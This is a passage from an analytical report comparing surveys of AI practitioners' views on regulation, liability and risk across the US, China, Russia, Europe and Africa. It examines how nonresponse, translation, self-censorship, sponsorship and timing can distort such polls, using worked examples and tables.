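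Of the US respondents, 56% answered "not far enough". A companion chapter, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, reports that 21% were unsure, so at most 23% worried more about too much regulation. Among those who took a side, at least 71% worried more about too little. That is fairly close to the 81% of Chinese large-model practitioners who wanted a mandatory framework, and the Chinese respondents didn't have to weigh too little regulation against too much. The two figures are not good evidence that practitioners in China want rules more than those in the United States do.

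But "not far enough" is as vague as "framework". One expert at a non-profit told McClain and colleagues that regulation should be limited so that the country can compete, but that having no guardrails "is wild". Someone with that view could answer "not far enough" when there are hardly any rules and "too far" once there are more, without changing her mind.

The AAAI respondents who opposed a pause were also open to control. According to The Decoder, 82% thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be under public control. This is more drastic than most safety rules, but respondents may have found it easy to accept because many of them didn't expect AGI soon.

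Practitioners may also prefer rules that developers set for themselves to rules that governments set. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* is a survey about a narrower subject, AI that could have experiences of its own, such as pain. On a scale where 0 is neutral, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives these averages for about 250 AI researchers:

- Developers should put safeguards in place now: +0.79
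- Governments should pass regulation now: −0.09
- Developers should never build such systems: −0.70

The public rated government regulation at +0.81, so it differed sharply from researchers on this question. Researchers may have thought it too early to legislate about machines that don't yet exist, and the gap could be much smaller for chatbots or software that sorts job applications.

### What developers say about the laws they have

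The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) questioned 15 practitioners, who considered the Act highly important. They most often described their knowledge of it as "basic", and seven spent less than ten hours a month complying with it and similar laws. They mostly worked through checklists by hand.

A larger survey, *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), covers small technology companies. The polling firm TechnoMetrica questioned 557 owners and senior managers in August and September 2025. About half of the companies developed AI. Among these developers, 59% said regulation had delayed their products, and 35% had removed or downgraded features to comply with EU rules.

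The App Association, the trade association behind the survey, emphasised these results. Its press release, *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, quotes the association's president warning American lawmakers against "a culture of compliance".

Other answers in the same survey suggest the opposite. Among all the companies, 61% expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. When asked about additional rules, 59% thought these would strengthen innovation and 15% thought they would weaken it. Only 9% picked unclear or restrictive regulation as their main concern about AI, compared with 33% who picked data security and privacy.

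A company can lose three months to paperwork and still think that customers will buy more AI once they trust it, but the survey doesn't prove that many companies are in this position. Developers who reported delays make up about 30% of the sample (0.51 × 0.59), and 61% of companies expect trust to increase sales. Those shares add up to less than 100%, so the two groups might not overlap. The answers are also weak evidence about the AI Act in particular, because the questions were about regulation in general, the most common change was to how products handle data, and 22% of the companies are in Britain, outside the EU.

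The London survey included a question about whether companies should be allowed to train AI on any publicly available text or images. Tech Brew reports that a quarter of researchers in industry thought they should, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were more likely than the public to say that companies should need the creators' explicit permission. A researcher's employer seems to matter here, which is unsurprising, since companies that train models would have to pay for that permission.

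Few researchers see regulation as their greatest worry. Only 4% of answers to the London survey's open question concerned it, and O'Donovan and colleagues included fears of too much, too little and badly designed regulation in that figure.

The available poll of Russian AI specialists is old. The Russian Association for Electronic Communications and HSE University conducted it, with support from Microsoft, for *Цифровая экономика от теории к практике* ("The digital economy from theory to practice", 2019). The published slides include no figures for the specialists' views on state regulation, but they list the main risks the specialists saw in AI for Russian business. Nearly half (48%) named trouble carrying out projects for lack of staff or tools, a concern that gives little reason to ask for a safety law. About a third each named disappointing returns, staff problems such as reluctance to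 learn, security, and cost.

Russia's digital ministry published the country's first general AI bill on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April, according to the law firm KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект* ("The digital ministry has presented a bill", 2026). *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that by June the drafters had dropped the compulsory labelling of AI content and postponed the rules on copyright and on liability for what AI systems produce. The bill still allowed only models developed mainly in Russia to receive state support or run on critical infrastructure. We searched in Russian and found no poll of developers on the bill, so we don't know whether they wanted it weakened. Most of the data specialists in Koval and Ushkin's study favoured a professional code of ethics, but that is quite different from a law because the profession writes it for itself.

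Many African respondents don't know what AI rules their countries have. In the five-country survey by Aryee and colleagues, whose respondents were mostly young and mostly Ghanaian, 49% were unfamiliar with any AI policy or regulation and 69% were unsure whether their country had a national AI policy. Nearly half couldn't say whether existing rules were adequate, so the survey shows what respondents want from a law rather than how they judge current ones. Most thought governments should lead, followed by universities and regional bodies such as the African Union. They wanted stronger data protection laws, certification of ethical AI, and audits for fairness.

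Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, interviewed 27 legal practitioners in Nigeria, who worried about data privacy and the lack of enforceable rules. Nigerian developers might share these concerns, or they might complain about the cost of complying. A brief search found no poll of Indian or Brazilian developers about their own countries' rules.

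### Developers' liability

None of these pollsters asked practitioners whether a developer should pay when an AI system causes harm, but what developers write about their own models gives a hint of their views. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found few explicit references to the AI Act on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing AI models. Developers who mentioned the Act often claimed to comply with it or wrote that the model's users were responsible for complying. Some stated that the Act didn't apply to their model. These statements dealt more with who is responsible than with how to comply.

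For example, a developer might publish a free model that ranks job applicants and add a note that employers must make sure they use it legally. This could be an attempt to avoid blame, but it could also be reasonable, because she can't know whether a stranger will use the model to hire nurses or to sort a club's mailing list. Developers who don't mention the Act may have no objection to liability, or may not know that the law could affect them.

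### International agreement

The evidence on international rules is just as indirect. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that machine-learning researchers had a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and little in national militaries. The survey measured trust rather than support for a treaty, though someone who trusts the United Nations more than an army might well support one. It also predates the present race between American and Chinese companies.

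Most of the Chinese students Corvino and Li surveyed doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025 and had them choose between pairs of invented proposals. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The two Chinese results are compatible, because governments can cooperate, for instance by sharing test results, while each keeps its own laws.

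*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they see and which remedies they favour. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, but says the survey could uncover some unexpected agreement. It also notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would like AI development to go more slowly, but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. A poll would need to ask separately whether respondents want a slowdown and whether they think an agreement is feasible, because a researcher who answers "no" to a treaty may only mean that it would never work.

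### Fear of catastrophe or trust in the state?

People might support regulation because AI frightens them or because they trust their government to handle it. Fear cannot explain most of the support for the Chinese framework, unless people who were optimistic about AI also feared a small chance of disaster. In that poll, 91% wanted the framework and 86% expected large models to have a positive effect on society, so at least 77% held both views.

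The Pew results similarly show a large gap between American adults and AI experts in concern about AI, but almost no gap in support for regulation. While 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, only 15% of experts were. About six in ten adults worried that regulation would not go far enough, as did 56% of experts. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another American comparison in which voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, although voters thought large-scale dangers were more likely than experts did.

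Trust in the state doesn't explain the experts' answers any better. McClain and colleagues found that 53% had little or no confidence in the American government to regulate AI effectively. Since 56% feared too little regulation, at least 9% held both views, and the true share is probably much higher. One university expert said that members of Congress didn't understand AI at all but that regulating it was very important. About as many experts, 55%, doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This doubt was more common among experts in universities (60%) than among those in private companies (39%). An expert who doubts the government can still want it to step in because she trusts companies even less.

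Only polls of the public compare the two explanations directly. Lundgren and Tallberg found that, within countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to say that it needs regulation, while trust in government made no difference. People who saw more risk also had a stronger preference for rules that put safety ahead of innovation.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of Americans, found that both perceived risk and trust in government to regulate AI predicted support for restrictions. This is compatible with Lundgren and Tallberg's result because the questions were about different measures. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which people can agree with without supporting any particular law. The American study measured support for slowing AI down and for banning AI smarter than people. Someone who thinks their government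 is incompetent may still want some rules but has good reason to hesitate before giving it the power to shut down an industry.

The same could be true of practitioners. In the Chinese poll, people in psychology and cognitive science were the most likely to expect harm to society from large models, and they supported a pause more than people in AI and computer science did, but support for the framework was high in every group. That pattern would make sense if fear most affects support for drastic measures, while almost anyone will accept a mild or undefined one. But none of the Chinese poll's reported questions were about trust in the state, and Pew's published results don't show whether the experts who worried most about AI were the ones who wanted more regulation, though Pew could check this with the answers it already has.

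## How far can these polls be trusted and compared?

Every way of choosing and questioning respondents introduces some error. If the error is about the same in every country, the country with the most worried researchers will still rank first. But if the error is larger in one country than in another, it can create a difference between them or hide a real one.

### People who don't answer

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors about the London survey. Of these, 7.6% began it, 5.3% finished it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. In its FAQ, AI Impacts compares its own survey's response rate of 15% with 4% for London, but the 15% covers everyone who answered at least one question, while the 4% covers only people included in the analysis. If we count everyone who finished, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for London.

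Most of the people invited to either survey didn't answer, which skews the results if they think differently from those who did. Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are worried about extinction. If 24% of the worried researchers reply and 12% of the others do, the pollster gets 150 answers, a response rate of 15%, and 60 of them come from worried researchers. The poll would put the worried share at 40%, when it is actually 25%.

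If a share *w* of researchers is worried and worried researchers are *k* times as likely to answer as others, the reported share is *kw* / (*kw* + 1 − *w*). The table uses this formula to calculate the true share from the reported one.

| Who is likelier to answer? | True share if a poll reports 40% | True share if a poll reports 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people, 3 times as likely | 18% | 32% |
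| Worried people, 2 times as likely | 25% | 41% |
| Worried people, 1.5 times as likely | 31% | 48% |
| Both equally likely | 40% | 58% |
| Unworried people, 1.5 times as likely | 50% | 67% |

The last column uses the share of 2023 AI Impacts respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A bias of only 1.5 to 1 would put the true share just under half, so it is less certain that *most* AI researchers see at least a 5% risk than that a great many do.

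A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 results, argued that one cannot learn much about researchers in general from a 15% response rate, and pointed out that some medical journals expect at least 60%. If 40% of respondents are worried, they make up 6% of everyone invited. The other 85% did not answer, so without further assumptions the share of invited researchers who are worried could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

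Paul Christiano replied that a bias of two or three to one was implausible. The invitation described the subject as progress in AI, so views on danger gave few people a reason to accept or refuse. The largest differences in response between groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5 to 1. He guessed that a reported 40% might really be 30% or 50%, which matches the table. His argument is persuasive against a threefold bias, but nobody has measured this bias, so he relies on his general sense of how large such effects are.

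To check the AI Impacts survey for bias, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Neither imbalance seems to have affected the main result much. Researchers in industry and universities gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, and women, whose answers were less extreme in both directions, were only about a tenth of those invited. But this check can't show whether respondents and nonrespondents with the same job, sex and country held different opinions.

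The FAQ also describes a worst case for people who quit partway. If the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the question on extinction, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. In 2024 the team gave people who declined to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them objected to what such research might lead to, such as calls to slow AI down. Twelve responses are too few to estimate how many sceptics stay away. The best evidence against a large bias is still that people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%.

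Existential risk was the main worry in only 3.4% of the London answers. The wording of the question affects that figure far more than nonresponse, which can't explain why it is so low. If people with that worry had been half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would still be only about 7%.

Comparisons between countries are more likely to be skewed, because people's reasons for answering may differ from one country to another. AI Impacts offered $50, which is worth more to a doctoral student in Dhaka than to an engineer in San Francisco. Its payment company refused to send rewards to some people, and the invitation warned that in some countries respondents could only give the money to charity. Nobody can calculate a response rate for the 2021 Chinese survey, because the number of people who saw the link on WeChat is unknown.

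### People who never get an invitation

O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 English-language papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, found 165,226 authors, and invited a random selection of them to answer a questionnaire in English. The survey therefore could not reach practitioners who build AI systems but never publish papers, or scientists who publish only in other languages, such as Russian.

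AI practitioners who publish in English have probably read more of what researchers in California and London write about AI than their colleagues who don't. A survey that reaches only those who publish in English may therefore make countries look more alike than they are.

Local polls can miss different groups of people, depending on how they recruit respondents. A poll link that spreads through WeChat reaches friends of friends of the pollster. A company that emails a questionnaire to its own customers misses people who buy only from competitors or distrust AI too much to buy it. These gaps alone could explain differences between a local poll and an international one.

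The same person can also count towards different countries in different polls. Anna, a hypothetical machine-learning engineer, studied in Novosibirsk and moved to Berlin in 2022. The London team recorded where people work, so she would count towards Germany in its data. Zhang and colleagues recorded where people took their first degree, so she would count towards Russia in theirs. A poll of companies in Russia wouldn't include her.

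Many Russian IT specialists left the country after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and they may hold different views from those who stayed. Suppose 39% of 1,000 specialists worry about military AI, and 300 of them emigrate. If 60% of the emigrants are worried, only 30% of those who stay are. Polls in Russia before and after the emigration would show worry falling from 39% to 30%, even though nobody had changed their mind. Neither Koval and Ushkin nor the Cloud.ru team polled before 2022, so their results can't show whether emigration had such an effect.

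### One question in two languages

The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A reader may take it to mean either a machine that can do everything people can or a system with many uses, such as a chatbot.

Polls can appear to show a difference in opinion when respondents only understood "AGI" differently. Suppose a pollster asks 200 engineers in Shenzhen whether AGI is dangerous. Half think of a machine as capable as a person, and 60 of these 100 say yes. The other half think of chatbots, and 20 of them say yes, so the pollster reports that 40% consider AGI dangerous. If 60% of American engineers say yes to the English question, the Chinese engineers will look much less worried, even though those who understood the question as the Americans did said yes at the same rate. This can also happen within one language. The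 London team didn't define AGI, so its respondents may have had different machines in mind.

The word "safety" causes a similar problem. The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian word *bezopasnost* cover both safety from accidents and security against attackers. When asked about "AI safety", a respondent in Moscow may therefore think of hackers, while one in Boston thinks of a malfunctioning system. That alone could make Russians seem more worried about cyberattacks than Americans. As with "alignment", pollsters can avoid the problem by using a plain description, such as "an AI system that its developers can no longer switch off".

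The standard check on a translated question is back-translation. One translator puts the English question into Chinese, and a second, who hasn't seen the original, puts the Chinese back into English. If "artificial general intelligence" comes back as "general-purpose AI", the pollster knows that the Chinese term is ambiguous. But a second translator who works in AI might recognise the term and write "artificial general intelligence", and the pollster would miss the ambiguity.

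It therefore helps to ask people what they think a question means. AI Impacts had test respondents explain aloud, as they took its survey, how they understood the questions and reached their answers. A pollster in Shenzhen could use the same method to find out whether some engineers were thinking of chatbots.

Statisticians can also test whether a scale means the same in two languages, a property they call **measurement invariance**. The test needs several statements about one attitude, such as four statements about worry over AI, each rated from 1 to 5. The usual model treats each rating as

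rating = *a* + *b* × worry,

where *a* is the rating that someone with no worry would give, and *b* is how much the rating rises with each extra unit of worry. Researchers check that the four statements belong together in both languages, then that each statement has the same *b*, and finally that it has the same *a*. Only if all three hold can they safely compare averages.

For example, German and Chinese researchers might be equally worried, at 2 units. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, both groups average 3 on three of the statements. In the fourth, the Chinese translator has replaced "concerned" with a word closer to "alarmed", which people are less likely to agree with. That lowers *a* to 0.4, so the Chinese average for that statement is 2.4. The pollster can detect the bad translation because the two groups' averages match on the other three statements. If the translator had used the stronger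 word in all four, every Chinese average would be 2.4, the test would show no problem, and the pollster would wrongly conclude that Chinese researchers worry less.

The test can't be applied to a single question. Corvino and Li's most striking contrast is that 17% of Chinese students saw AI as a threat to the human race, compared with 44% of American adults. This contrast relies on one question in each language, so checking it would require new data.

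### Answers that people keep to themselves

A respondent may understand a question and still give a safe answer instead of their real opinion. Researchers try to measure this with a **list experiment**, which lets people report a sensitive opinion without anyone learning that they hold it.

Suppose a pollster wants to know how many engineers in an authoritarian country think their own army's AI could escape human control. She divides 1,000 engineers at random into two groups of 500. The first group sees three harmless statements:

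- I use an AI tool every day.
- Every child should learn programming at school.
- I would rather work at home than in an office.

The second group sees the same three and a fourth, "Our army's AI could escape human control." Everyone reports only *how many* statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.7 on average and the second with 2.0, the extra 0.3 must come from the fourth statement, so about 30% of engineers agree with it. If only 18% agree when she asks directly, about 12% of the engineers are hiding their opinion. She can't tell whether an engineer who answered "2" agrees with the fourth statement. An answer of "4" does reveal that he agrees with it, so pollsters choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all three.

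Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, used this method with 3,000 Russians on 4 April 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine. The harmless items were payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and measures to prevent abortion, and the sensitive item was the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine. When asked directly, 68% supported these actions, but the list method gave an estimate of 53%. The gap was 20 points (66% against 46%) among people who said they avoid risks, and small among risk-takers. In the published version, which used different data, the overall gap was about 10 points.

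People may also misstate their views for reasons other than fear. In another experiment by Chapkovski and Schaub, people who got most of their news from television were especially supportive when asked directly (87%), but on the list they were about as supportive as everyone else. Some may simply have given the opinion they thought most people held.

List experiments can also show concealment where there is none. In a Russian experiment described by PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, the "sensitive" item was support for Fidel Castro, whom Russians can criticise without danger. The list estimate of his support was still nine points below the 60% who said directly that they supported him, probably because the method lowered it. If the method lowered Chapkovski and Schaub's estimate by the same amount, only six of their 15 points would be real concealment.

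Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*. Putin looked 10 to 20 points less popular in their list experiments than in opinion polls. After similar tests with harmless items, they concluded that he was probably about as popular as the polls suggest.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) found that people in China overstated their support for the regime by 16 to 22 percentage points when asked directly. Self-censorship was most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Chapkovski and Schaub also found that younger people in Russia were more likely to conceal their views. AI developers tend to be young, urban and well paid, so they may be more likely to give safe answers on political subjects.

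*In Search of Self-Censorship*, however, compared how often people skip questions about their government with how often they skip harmless ones. By this measure, people in many authoritarian countries self-censored no more than people in democracies, which suggests that the questions may not be very sensitive there. But self-censorship was higher in countries without electoral competition for the top office, and China has none. People who fear the authorities may also answer falsely rather than skip a question, because skipping it could look suspicious.

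Whether this applies to AI depends on the question. A fear of superintelligence is probably fairly safe to express in China, since Yi Zeng has expressed his in a state newspaper. Corvino and Li's students ranked surveillance or loss of privacy first among AI's dangers even though they had given the pollsters their WeChat IDs. They may have been thinking of companies rather than the state, though. A question about the army's drones or the quality of the government's AI rules would be riskier to answer.

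Questions about regulation may fall between the two. In the 2023 Chinese poll, 81% of people who worked on large models supported a mandatory framework. Nobody knows whether they overstated their support, but if they did so as much as Robinson and Tannenberg's respondents, the true figure would be between 59% and 65%, not far above the 56% of American experts who feared too little regulation.

People in democracies also give safe answers. In an anonymous survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, 60% said they used AI tools, but 90% thought the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report. Some students may have hidden their own use, though others may have overestimated their classmates' use. An engineer in California who fears the system her employer is building may worry about her manager and answer as cautiously as an engineer in Beijing.

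A brief search found no poll that used a list experiment to measure beliefs about AI risk, though researchers have used the method to study cheating with AI. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, found that Vietnamese students concealed such cheating when asked directly. Newton, of Swansea University, used a modified list to estimate that 22% of the British students he surveyed had cheated in the 2023/24 academic year.

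Pollsters who study AI practitioners would need much larger samples to do the same. If the number of statements people agree with typically varies by 0.9 around the average, the margin of error in the example with 1,000 engineers is

1.96 × √(0.9²/500 + 0.9²/500) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 for the direct question. With the roughly 70 people who worked on large models in the 2023 Chinese poll, the margin would be about 42 points. AI Impacts had enough respondents in 2023 for a useful list experiment, but few of them worked in authoritarian countries for certain, because the published comparisons record where people studied.

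### Who pays for the poll

Sponsors influence polls mainly through the choice of questions. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risk, paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked every respondent about extinction. Cloud.ru, which sells AI services, asked IT specialists about trust and everyday drawbacks. The App Association, which represents technology companies, asked whether regulation had delayed their products. These questions are all reasonable, but even honest answers to them would give three very different impressions of what people in AI worry about.

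Researchers at state institutes have reasons to avoid certain questions. AI Impacts could ask about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, but Zeng, who works at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, would have found it awkward to offer Chinese respondents that option. His survey with Sun let people name any risk of strong AI, but an open question is a weak substitute if respondents also prefer to avoid the subject.

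A sponsor's name can also affect who answers a poll. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and some with none. Response rates to the first round of emails were between 8% and 9% for every combination. Grace cautions that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The results do suggest that the link to MIRI, a well-known safety organisation, didn't attract many more worried researchers.

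Results that don't suit a sponsor deserve more trust than those that do, because the sponsor had little reason to produce them. Zeng had signed the open letter calling for a pause, yet his centre reported that only a third of its respondents wanted one. The App Association warned against European-style rules, though its own survey showed that most companies expected regulation to speed up the adoption of AI. However, readers can't tell from published results what a sponsor chose not to publish. Only registering the questions and analysis in advance would help with that, as Grace and colleagues did in 2023.

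### When people answered

AI has changed so quickly that a poll's date can matter as much as its location. Most of the polls of practitioners outside the English-speaking world took place before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

| Period | Poll | Main respondents |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Conference authors, many countries |
| May–July 2021 | Zeng and Sun | Mostly people outside AI, China |
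| March–April 2023 | CLAI and CAIEG | AI professionals and others, China |
| August–December 2023 | Koval and Ushkin | Data specialists, Russia |
| October 2023 | Grace and colleagues | Conference authors, many countries |
| April 2024 | Corvino and Li | Students, China |
| June–July 2024 | O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI papers, 92 countries |
| June–August 2024 | Klymenko and colleagues | AI developers, mostly in continental Europe |
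| December 2024 | Cloud.ru survey | IT specialists, Russia |
| September–November 2025 | Delphi study | AI risk experts, mostly in North America and Europe |
| April–July 2026 | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Security professionals, United States |

In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. That shift is larger than the 11-year gap in 2023 between researchers educated in Asia and everyone else. If one pollster had surveyed Asia in 2023 and another had surveyed the rest of the world in 2022, the difference in timing alone could have more than doubled the apparent gap between regions. Reversing the years could have eliminated it.

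The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a cleaner measure because it compares answers from the same people. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, experts rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events, raised their average more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

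These are moderate changes for nine months, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. Opinions about AI's importance may be steadier than predictions about when particular systems will arrive. A change in expected impact doesn't show whether people became more afraid.

Some forecasts began to look out of date before the panel had finished answering. Experts predicted the length of software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Two experts in the same city who answered a few weeks apart could therefore have had quite different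 AI systems in mind.

In the 2023 Chinese poll, only about 27% of people who worked on large models wanted a pause, while more than half of AI researchers in the 2026 survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. This difference doesn't show that Chinese practitioners are more eager to press ahead, because the Chinese respondents answered within three weeks of GPT-4's release and might answer differently now.
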